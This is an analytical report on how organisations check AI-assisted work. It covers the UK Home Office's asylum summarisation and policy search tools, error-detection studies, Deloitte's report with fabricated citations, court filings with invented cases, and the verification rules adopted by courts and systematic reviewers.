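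The model is old, and the researchers deliberately used a simple method. They gave Claude five documents at a time along with the whole task, which may have made close comparison difficult. Later tests had better results, though on the different task of finding mistakes within a scientific paper. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of the frontier models and commercial tools he tested caught 71 and the worst caught 30. In *ProReviewer* (2026), however, the best system caught only 27% of 115 errors, each planted in a different paper. That system used a small model, and an error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness. Some of the missed errors appeared in the system's working log but not in its review.

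Different models miss different errors, so combining them helps. Together, all of Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. But combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 of the checker's flags on published papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

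That share would probably be lower for a summary with few errors. An account with 40 statements and a 2% error rate contains 0.8 errors on average. If a model catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct statements, it will flag about 2.4 statements per account, of which about 0.5 are real errors. The investigator would check two or three statements instead of 40, but 27% of accounts would still contain an error, even if the investigator judged every flag correctly.

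*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance payments, illustrates the value of also checking some unflagged material. It compares reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with a combined method, in which officials also gave other cases an ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors than the main scenario assumed, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 met it with the combined method. The combined method was more sensitive to mistakes by the people handling the flags, because flagged cases did not get another review.

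Ratings from other models can also help a person decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted errors, this time in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average score from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the other models' ratings.

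## Trials and user surveys in working organisations

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office tried out two AI tools on real asylum claims, with the staff who normally decide them. These decision-makers rely largely on two kinds of text: the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condensed the transcript. The other, Asylum Policy Search, answered typed questions by finding and summarising the relevant country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

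| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would go on using the tool | 65% | 54% |

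### What the time savings include

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, decision-makers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Users told the department that the summary refreshed their memory of the case and showed them what the claim was about. Some said it saved them very little time, because it did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple. A decision-maker who doubted a date in the summary had to search up to 50 pages for it.

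The policy search tool did give references, and its users had to open the full country note before relying on an answer. They said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. They saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when writing the decision. However, a smaller share wanted to keep this tool than wanted to keep the summaries, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. The two groups were doing different tasks, and it may be easier to find something in a country note than in a long interview, so the smaller share does not mean that references put people off.

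Later accounts sometimes confuse the two tools. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, applies the complaint about missing references to the policy search tool, but in the evaluation it concerns the summaries.

The 23-minute saving does not count the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI, so the average saving per summary produced was closer to 21 minutes. The evaluation does not report how long the checks took. If they averaged more than 21 minutes per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. That is quite possible, because finding what a summary omits means reading the transcript, which took unaided decision-makers 72 minutes.

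The figure is also less certain than it looks. Participants recorded their own times and knew whether they had the tool. Each group logged an average of only about three cases per person in eight weeks across the two phases. If people logged only some of their cases, those logged with the tool may have differed in difficulty from those logged without it. The department chose the offices because they were available, and the evaluation does not explain how staff were divided between the two groups. If more experienced staff tended to get the tool, they might have read faster even without it.

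The pilots took place in different offices, and each tested one tool on its own, so the two savings cannot be added to give an hour per case.

### Whether the tools affected decisions

The Home Office concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions. It based this on a dip-sample, in which assessors checked some of the decisions using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed in each group, and the assessors attributed none of the failures to the tools.

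The evaluation does not give the size of the dip-sample, but the number of logged cases puts a limit on what it could have detected. Suppose the assessors had scored all 334 decisions made with summaries and all 95 made without, and about half had passed. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/334 + 1/95)) = 11 percentage points.

Even then, the pilot could easily have missed a fall in the pass rate from 51% to 41%, and a smaller sample would have had a wider margin of error. Assessors would need to score about 1,560 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 51% to 46%.

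A starting rate of about 51% is realistic. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports the results of the department's routine sampling for the year in which the pilots took place. John Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work in this area. The sample contained 3,069 decisions:

| Calibre score | Meaning | Share of decisions |
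|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Minor errors at most | 51% |
| 3 or 4 | At least one serious error, but the outcome was probably right | 42% |
| 5 | A critical error, and the outcome was probably wrong or the error concerned a matter such as safeguarding | 7% |

With so many decisions already flawed, it would be hard to identify a few more that a summary had caused. The scores are also open to doubt, because the inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the 12 months to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the assessors' work, but some offices did not do these checks. In the year to March 2025, only 28% of the checks on decisions had a satisfactory result.

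More worryingly, in a separate exercise in August and September 2025, the department's chief casework team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence. In routine sampling over roughly the same period, only 6% of decisions were judged probably wrong. Tuckett cautions that the casework team's review was a single limited exercise. It also covered only grants, whereas the routine sample included refusals. Even so, the result of an assessment seems to depend heavily on who does it and how.

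Assessors might also miss the kind of harm a summary is likely to cause. Suppose a claimant mentions on page 37 of a transcript that the police arrested her brother, the summary leaves this out, and the decision letter never refers to it. The letter may still read well, so an assessor would notice the gap only by reading the transcript, and might still have no reason to connect it with the summary.

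Appeals would be a more independent test, but a slow one. In 2025 they took nearly 50 weeks on average, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, an information service on immigration law. Claimants appeal against refusals, so appeals would also be of little help in identifying wrongly granted claims. Tuckett found that since the Home Office changed its casework software, it had been unable to give its decision-making offices data on the outcomes of appeals against their decisions.

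The finding is also limited because decision-makers in the pilot never worked from the 9% of summaries that the specialists had rejected. At best, the pilot shows that summaries did no obvious harm once an expert had checked every one.

### Whether staff still read the transcript

The Home Office's main assurance about the summaries is that people do not rely on them alone. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament on 28 April, states that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. A month earlier, when asked about the merits of using AI, Norris cited the saving of 23 minutes per transcript.

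Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that these two statements are in tension. The 23 minutes were saved by spending less time reviewing transcripts, so in his view the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

The objection is fair, but both statements could be true. For a 50-page transcript, 72 minutes is nearly a minute and a half per page, and 49 minutes is about a minute. People can read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and many decision-makers were returning to a case they had met before. But they could also have taken the same time by reading half the pages carefully and skimming the rest. The pilot recorded how long people spent on the transcript, not how much of it they read. This matters because someone who skips page 37 cannot notice that the summary omits the brother's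 arrest described there.

A decision-maker can also read all the evidence without checking the summary against it. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) complain that caseworkers have no duty to verify the AI's output against the source. A decision-maker might follow the minister's rule by reading the transcript first, then write the decision a week later with only the summary open.

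Staff have strong reasons to save time. In the inspectors' July 2025 survey, 84% of 252 decision-makers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Half disagreed that they regularly met their targets, and the department raised its productivity targets that month. The quality checks might not reveal skipped pages. According to Norris, assessors check whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, but they have to infer this from the finished decision.

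### From the pilots to everyday use

Both tools are now in general use. Policy search had reached every decision-making office by July 2025, and the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, as Norris confirmed the next day. Open Rights Group gave January 2026 as the planned date for the summary tool. In an answer on 20 April, Norris described both tools as in use but also said the summary tool had not yet been rolled out.

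Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Illingworth notes that no published government document names the model. The summaries therefore probably come from a model well behind current models. A better model might make fewer errors, but that would need a separate test.

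The checks on summaries changed completely between the pilot and the rollout:

| | Pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after a second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful as an introduction to the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

The newer figures come from replies to freedom of information requests. Illingworth reports that specialists passed 139 of the 203 summaries and failed 45 at the first review, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. The 56 summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 of them failed, or 15% of the original 203.

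Open Rights Group argues that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the 95% interval around 15% runs from about 10% to 20%, so the rate may well have risen. But the pilot's rate and the current one measure different things. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new marking form has five criteria, one of which, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The current rate may therefore not count some summaries with serious omissions.

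Open Rights Group also calculates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced in those four months. It estimates that there were 70,000 summaries by multiplying the average number of cases the department handles in a month by four. The Home Office has not disclosed the actual number, but 70,000 looks too high, because Tuckett reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. Even if the tool had produced only 20,000 summaries, though, the specialists would have checked 1% of them.

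Specialists now check almost none of the summaries, although the pilot relied on those checks as a safeguard. If about 15% of summaries fail, a decision-maker who reads 100 will see about 15 bad ones, and a specialist will probably have checked none of those 15. Claimants would be well placed to spot missing facts, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that AI has summarised their interview. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group argues that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful.

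Policy search is now checked even less. In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. The department logs every question put to the tool, according to an earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. If the log also contains the answers, the department could compare a random sample of them with the country notes they cite.

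Nobody has yet shown whether the savings lasted after the pilots. Open Rights Group found that the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures do not support the claim that the summaries have sped up the system, but they do not show that the summaries slowed it down either. The queue had shrunk since the previous year, leaving fewer cases to decide, and staff numbers may also have changed. To isolate the tool's effect, the department would have needed to introduce it in some offices before others and compare them.

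The 2025 evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously afterwards and then evaluating them on a larger scale. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The chief inspector's office, which is deciding what to inspect next year, has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools.

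### What users can and cannot report

One of the pilot's most widely quoted results is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The evaluation appears to take this from the 26 survey replies, which would make it six people. Another 34 users in that phase did not reply, so the true share among all 60 could be anywhere from 10% (6 users), if all the non-respondents were fully confident, to 67% (40 users), if none were. In the second phase only 6 of the 45 users replied, so the department left their answers out.

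A higher response rate would have made the figure more precise, but the figure still would not have measured accuracy. Users cannot judge how much a summary has omitted unless they know the transcript well. The 77% who felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly would presumably have felt the same about a clear, fluent summary that left out one important fact. Low confidence may even be useful, since users who have doubts are more likely to check the source.

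Users' reports are also weak evidence about over-reliance, because people often don't notice their own automation bias. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, including 11 in the summary pilot, none of whom felt that the summary had affected a decision.

Users are much better at describing the problems they encounter. Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and several complained that references were missing. The designers could act on both complaints, which a log of time saved would not have revealed.

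A survey can also uncover uses that managers do not know about, provided it asks about more than the approved tools. In the inspectors' survey, which allowed multiple answers, 95 decision-makers had used policy search and 6 had used the summary tool, which was not yet in general use. Another option, other AI tools, was chosen by 38 people, most of whom had also used policy search. The inspectors separately found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose.

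The same survey shows how easily opinions about a tool can mislead. When asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 people agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 had no view either way, a total of 138 ratings. But 142 of the 252 respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they had not yet used any AI tool, leaving only 110 users. At least 28 people must therefore have rated tools they said they had never used. When asked about productivity, 55 people thought the tools had helped and 38 disagreed. This is much less favourable than a saving of 37 minutes per case would suggest, though the question covered every AI tool and not just policy search.

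Relying on users to report bad output works even less well. The Home Office set up an inbox where caseworkers can flag problems with summaries. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports in four months. In the same period, specialists who looked at only 203 summaries found 30 that failed both reviews. The low number of reports is not evidence that the summaries are sound, because caseworkers may have corrected for other errors without reporting them, or may not have noticed them.

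Opinions from a pilot go out of date quickly when staff turnover is high. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, and they typically stayed about 11 months. Many current users of the summaries will have joined after the pilot ended. Tuckett found that recent recruits often lacked experience in analysing evidence and that their training did not make up for it. These recruits may like the summaries more than the pilot's users did, and be less able to tell when something is missing from one.

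### A trial that could detect missing evidence

An organisation can test for lost evidence without surveying opinions or waiting for outcomes to change. In the asylum case, an experienced caseworker would read each transcript, without seeing a summary, and list the ten facts that matter most to the claim. The organisation would then randomise, case by case, whether the decision-maker received a summary. Afterwards, someone who did not know which cases had summaries would count how many of the ten facts the decision-maker took into account in each case.

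This needs far fewer cases than a comparison of pass rates, because each case supplies ten observations. If decision-makers normally overlook 5% of important facts and the summaries raise this to 10%, a trial with about 430 facts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 43 cases per group, but omissions tend to cluster in the same cases, so the trial might need two or three times as many. If staff will receive summaries that no specialist has filtered, the trial would have to use unfiltered summaries too. It should also measure everyone's time, including the time spent checking the summaries.

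The investigator's office in the port case could run a smaller version of this trial. A colleague who knows a closed case would list its most important emails. Investigators new to that case would then write an account of it, half starting from the AI's draft and half from the emails that passed triage. The office would compare how many of the listed emails each group used and how long the work took. A survey could help explain the results. For instance, investigators might report that they stopped opening the references because each one took too long to load.

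## Published failures and the rules professions have adopted

Some errors in AI output are found only after someone has filed or published it, when an opponent, a judge or an academic looks up a source. The resulting judgments and letters can show how the people responsible for the text missed an error, which surveys and pilots rarely show.

### A report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on an IT system that helps enforce welfare claimants' obligations. Fortune (2025) put the report's price at $290,000.

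Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. After finishing the analysis, its staff used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, for what the letter calls publishing tasks. They pasted in a prepared summary of Deanna Amato's real court case against the Commonwealth of Australia and asked for a shorter version. They also pasted in a source list and draft citations, and asked for complete citations in the right style.

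The shorter summary contained errors, and the citations included two books that do not exist and an article that nobody could find. Both tasks look safe because the staff already had the material and only wanted it tidied up. Another citation gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to a journalist's enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report cited Carney's article in support of design principles for the system, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, correcting the title would not have made it a suitable source. Fortune also reports a fabricated quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

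Deloitte's letter says staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A sentence-by-sentence comparison of the two summaries should have exposed anything the tool had added or changed. Software could also have flagged every title in the finished citations that was missing from the source list. Instead, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors and alerted the media. A journalist's enquiry reached the department seven weeks after the date on the report.

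The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. It demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11 and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte claimed in its letter that it had. Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That assurance followed a review directed by Deloitte's own chief risk officer, so it is weaker than an outside check. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the corrected September report named the approved code-analysis tool but not the tools Deloitte had used for the summary and citations.

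### Three court filings

A US court penalised a lawyer for not properly investigating his client's claims. In the appeal, another lawyer at the same firm filed a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations, 15 attributed to real cases and one to an opponent's brief. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists these quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief. One was that an earlier court had reversed a penalty it had actually affirmed.

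The judges found the errors themselves. When they asked the lawyer how she had verified the brief, she did not describe any steps, and they concluded that she had taken none. She first blamed public versions of the cases, then admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that a more candid answer would probably have reduced the fine. Her side had already got the original penalty set aside, so the false quotations did not make it lose the appeal.

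In London, a trainee barrister seeking temporary housing for a homeless man cited five cases that do not exist. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, reports that one reference number belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. The trainee also wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the statute uses the word "may".

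The council's solicitor could not find the cases and wrote to the law centre that had hired the trainee. The centre did not usually check barristers' citations. It sent a reply drafted by the trainee, calling the errors cosmetic. A judge ordered the trainee and the centre to pay £2,000 each and had them both referred to their regulators. The trainee denied using AI, and the court never established where the cases came from. It considered that either she had included them deliberately or her denial was untrue, but decided not to start contempt proceedings.

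*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's check applied only to the first draft, just as an elusion sample applies only to the discards it came from, so the rewritten brief needed a new check.

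### Why the cases give no error rate

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known list of such court cases. On 12 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. In 885 of the US cases, people were representing themselves. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 18 for 2023 and 2024 combined to 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 so far.

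This rise may reflect more use of AI, closer checking by judges, or more people reporting cases to Charlotin. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without attracting attention. The 361 cases would be 3.6% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.04% of a million. The list can't be used to rank tools either, because only 117 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers name one, and nobody has counted how many error-free filings each tool helped to write.

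A case reaches the list only if someone notices the error, a court discusses it, and the decision becomes public. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list does not track all fake citations or all use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) notes that courts miss some hallucinations and notice others without mentioning them, and that most US state trial court decisions come without a detailed written order.

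Invented cases are more likely than other errors to get through all these stages. A solicitor can search for a case name in a minute, and there is little to argue about if the case does not exist. To show that a brief misdescribes a real case, the solicitor must read the judgment and may have to argue about what it means. Courts may also leave misdescriptions out of their counts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York case in which the judge excluded real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although the judge called such citations grossly misleading.

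A breakdown of recorded errors probably reflects this. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. If an invented case were five times as likely to be recorded as a misrepresented one, the tools would have produced about 2.5 misrepresentations for every invented case (26 ÷ (53 ÷ 5)).

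In Hagar and colleagues' test on documents about TikTok, where the researchers looked for every kind of error, invented names and numbers were rare and misdescriptions were common. Some of the difference must come from the task, since those tools were given the documents, whereas a chatbot asked for legal precedents may be relying on its training data. But the three categories in LawDistrict's analysis add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for omissions, and a brief that omits an important case contains no false citation for a reader to look up.

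### What systematic reviewers have agreed

The most detailed of the new rules come from four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, November 2025) applies the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Nine of its 13 authors also worked on RAISE, so the statement is not an independent assessment of the recommendations.

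Authors may use AI under human oversight if they can show that it will not make the review less rigorous. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, including any effect the AI has on them. They should settle and describe their use of AI in the protocol, the plan they write before starting the review. They should also justify their choice of tool there, with evidence that it works well enough for that particular review.

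Flemyng and colleagues advise trusting a tool's test results more when the test's subject matter is closer to that of the new review, and running a pilot if doubt remains. For example, a team reviewing research on the social meaning of gaze could not rely on the high recall that Li and colleagues measured for materials science, and would have to try the tool on some of its own records first.

Authors must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including decisions about which studies to include, data extraction, assessments of bias and text that sums up the strength of the evidence. The report should give the tool's name and version, the dates of use, what it did, how the team validated it, its limitations and any interest the authors have in it. Authors should also publish the prompts and outputs where practical. They generally don't need to mention AI that only improves spelling,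 grammar or manuscript structure.

The statement sets no minimum recall and no number of outputs to check. A fixed figure would work badly for some reviews, since missing one small study may barely affect a pooled result but could matter greatly in a review of rare side effects. Without one, however, two teams can both claim to follow the statement after very different amounts of checking. Flemyng and colleagues also recognise that the alternative to AI may be poor. In rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone, they cite an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study and suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer.

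### How courts came to accept assisted review

Lawyers have used classifiers to select documents for disclosure since well before language models. McQuillen and McCann (2026) write in *AI and the evolution of document review and production* that courts in many countries have accepted continuous active learning over more than a decade, partly because of the evidence the process produces. A legal team can report its estimated recall and precision, based on a random sample of the documents set aside, and keep a log of training decisions. Lawyers typically stop reading once recall reaches 80% to 85%.

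An opponent who doubts the result can therefore challenge specific choices, such as the sample size or the definition of relevance. English procedure encourages the two sides to discuss these points early. Engel explains in *AI in document review* that Practice Direction 57AD, a set of court rules on disclosure, requires the parties to co-operate on making disclosure reliable and efficient, including by using technology.

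Acceptance by courts does not make every validation sound. In the Redgrave study, the usual test, which checks the documents the software discarded, missed the reviewers' mistakes. The two sides should therefore agree on which documents to sample and who will label them blind, as well as on a target for recall.

McQuillen and McCann write that courts have not yet developed comparable standards for reviews by language models. They recommend random sampling of the model's decisions, a record of prompts and settings, links from outputs to source text, and human review of high-stakes decisions. Their law firm, MinterEllison, sells such reviews, so it has an interest in courts accepting them. The recommendations are still sensible, because sampling works for any kind of software. Engel reports that a draft English guide on using generative AI in document review was open for comment until June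 2025. A panel she describes raised the possibility of court rules on acceptable prompts, which could prevent disputes after a review has finished.

### Why lawyers treat privilege more cautiously

Before handing over relevant documents, lawyers remove those protected by privilege, chiefly confidential communications between a client and its lawyers about legal advice. Many still have people check for privilege by reading documents one by one. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) explains that classifiers have been less effective at finding privileged documents than at finding relevant ones.

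Privilege depends on who took part in a conversation as well as on the words. In the port case, an email from the finance director to the company's lawyer about the agent's contract might be privileged, but copying in someone outside the company could remove the protection, even if the text stayed the same. When an Arnold & Porter lawyer used Relativity's privilege tool on about 500,000 documents, another lawyer at the firm first spent nearly two weeks working out which people and firms were on the client's side.

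Missing a privileged email also has worse consequences than missing a relevant one. If triage misses a relevant email, the company can hand it over later. If it misses a privileged one, the other side may read the company's legal advice and can't unlearn it. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 emails the company is about to disclose are privileged. A tool with 95% recall, well above the level lawyers usually accept for relevance, would let 10 of them through.

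The Arnold & Porter lawyer estimates that the tool cut costs by 75% compared with reading everything. People still sampled the documents that the tool had marked as privileged and not privileged, and looked more closely at the doubtful categories. The account treats this review as part of the supervising lawyer's responsibility for the tool's decisions. It covers one case and does not say how many privileged documents got through, so it is better evidence about cost than about safety.

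### Rules for court filings

Courts have mostly relied on existing duties to govern the use of language models in legal research and drafting. In *Ayinde*, Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before relying on it. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI-assisted research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their colleagues comply, and courts can ask in future cases whether they took those steps.

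The US court that decided *Fletcher* had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. It dropped the proposal after many of the 13 public comments argued that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. Other courts have gone further. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state changed its rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Another federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months in June and required their firm to certify its filings for two years, according to Vaquill AI.

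Some courts require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI. Supporters argue that labels help judges decide which filings to double-check. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice objects that AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use, so every filing will soon carry the label. This is a good argument against a bare statement that a lawyer used AI, but a weaker one against the systematic reviewers' approach, under which teams report what the tool did and how they checked it. For example, a judge who is told that a model shortened the summaries of six cases can compare those six with the judgments.

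### Which failures the rules would have stopped

The three sets of rules put the burden in different places:

| | Systematic reviews | Assisted review for disclosure | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | Evidence that the tool suits this review, with a pilot if needed | A sample of the discards before the lawyers rely on the result | Generally none for the tool; lawyers check its output |
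| Traceability | Prompts, outputs and data published where practical | A log of training decisions and validation results | Citations that a reader can look up, but usually no record of prompts |
| Disclosure of AI use | Required if the AI makes or suggests judgements | Parties in England must co-operate on technology | Required by some courts only |
| Named responsibility | The review's authors | The supervising lawyer | The lawyer who signs; in England, leaders must also ensure compliance |

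If people had followed them, some of the rules would have stopped errors described above, while others would have stopped none directly:

| Rule | Errors it would have stopped | Errors that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited | The five invented cases in London; Deloitte's invented books and article | A real case with its meaning changed, depending on how courts read "accurately" |
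| Check research against authoritative sources | Nearly all the errors in the three filings | A relevant case that the research never found |
| Label AI-assisted work | None directly, though readers would have had a reason to look | Anything that readers then fail to notice |
| Justify and report AI that makes or suggests judgements | Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI, and perhaps the errors if a pilot had exposed them | Errors too rare to appear in a pilot |
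| Sample what the software set aside | None of the four failures | Any error in a summary or citation |

If courts read the first rule narrowly, it covers only the lowest rungs of the ladder of references. Confirming that each case exists would not have exposed the false quotations in *Fletcher*, because the cases were real. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed them, but only reading the decision would have exposed the claim that a court had reversed a penalty it had affirmed.

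Deloitte's errors also show how a reporting rule can fail when it is unclear which tasks it covers. The systematic reviewers' statement covers extracting bibliographic data but generally exempts help with grammar and structure. A team that regarded completing citations as formatting could easily have decided that it had nothing to report. It would be safer to judge a task by what the tool can change, because a tool that can alter a title, a date or the account of a judgment can introduce a factual error, whatever the user calls the task.

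In all four cases, a duty to check already existed, so another general instruction to be careful would probably have changed little. Deloitte said in its letter that it had trained its staff to review all AI output against source materials. More than a year before the council's solicitor looked for the five cases, the barristers' professional body in England and Wales had warned its members to verify AI output.

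A rule is harder to ignore if complying with it produces something that another person can inspect. The problem in the London case began to emerge when the law centre asked the trainee for copies of the five judgments and she could not supply them. If the centre had required a copy of each judgment, with the relevant passage marked, before filing anything, it would have discovered this before the council and the court became involved. The same requirement would have exposed the quotations in *Fletcher*, because there would have been no such passages to mark.

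Copies of the cited cases don't reveal cases that a brief leaves out. Solicitors in England and Wales must tell the court about relevant cases likely to have a material effect on the outcome, but only those they know of. A solicitor who relies on an AI summary that omits an unfavourable case may never learn of the case.

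## Which judgements should stay with people

Courts and systematic reviewers have adopted rules that make a named person responsible for AI-assisted work, but the rules mostly leave open which parts of it that person has to do. One reason to keep a task with people is that they do it better than the available tools. A separate reason is accountability, because somebody has to answer for the result to those it affects.

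Evidence can overturn the argument that people should keep a judgement because they perform better at it. If a tool reliably finds more of the port company's relevant emails than a team of reviewers does, the investigator has no performance reason to insist on the team. Better accuracy does not remove the need for accountability, however. A finance director charged with bribery is entitled to hear the case and answer it, even if the tool has an excellent record in other people's cases.

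### Meaning that depends on context

People seem to have their clearest advantage over AI in interpreting what others mean. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers on the Home Office's asylum tools, cites 2024 research in which language models struggled with ambiguous wording and the subtext of short stories. The barristers expect the same trouble with asylum interviews, where claimants may only imply important facts. This is plausible, but the research used older models and did not test them on interviews.

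A tool can fail at interpretation because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the information. The port case has examples of how much depends on information:

| Question | What the emails show | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the sales manager joking about "another gift to the harbour master's pension"? | One remark | His other emails, and colleagues who know his humour |
| Does "port fees" mean bribes? | A phrase that recurs | The port's official list of charges |
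| Why did the finance director not reply on 14 March? | No reply | Phone records, a leave calendar, the director's own account |
| Did the director know, as the sales manager says, or not, as the agent says? | Two conflicting statements | What each of them gains by saying so, and whether either has lied before |

A model could use most of the evidence in the last column if someone supplied it. But a summariser working only from the emails cannot obtain the phone records or interview the director. An investigator can, and may also realise that the silence needs explaining. This is a good reason to leave such questions with the investigator, but it does not show that people interpret the same text better.

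Human decision-makers often work from the same limited file as a model. As Open Rights Group's barristers note, the official who decides an asylum claim may not have interviewed the claimant. In that case, the official judges credibility from a transcript, as a model would, but can also ask for another interview.

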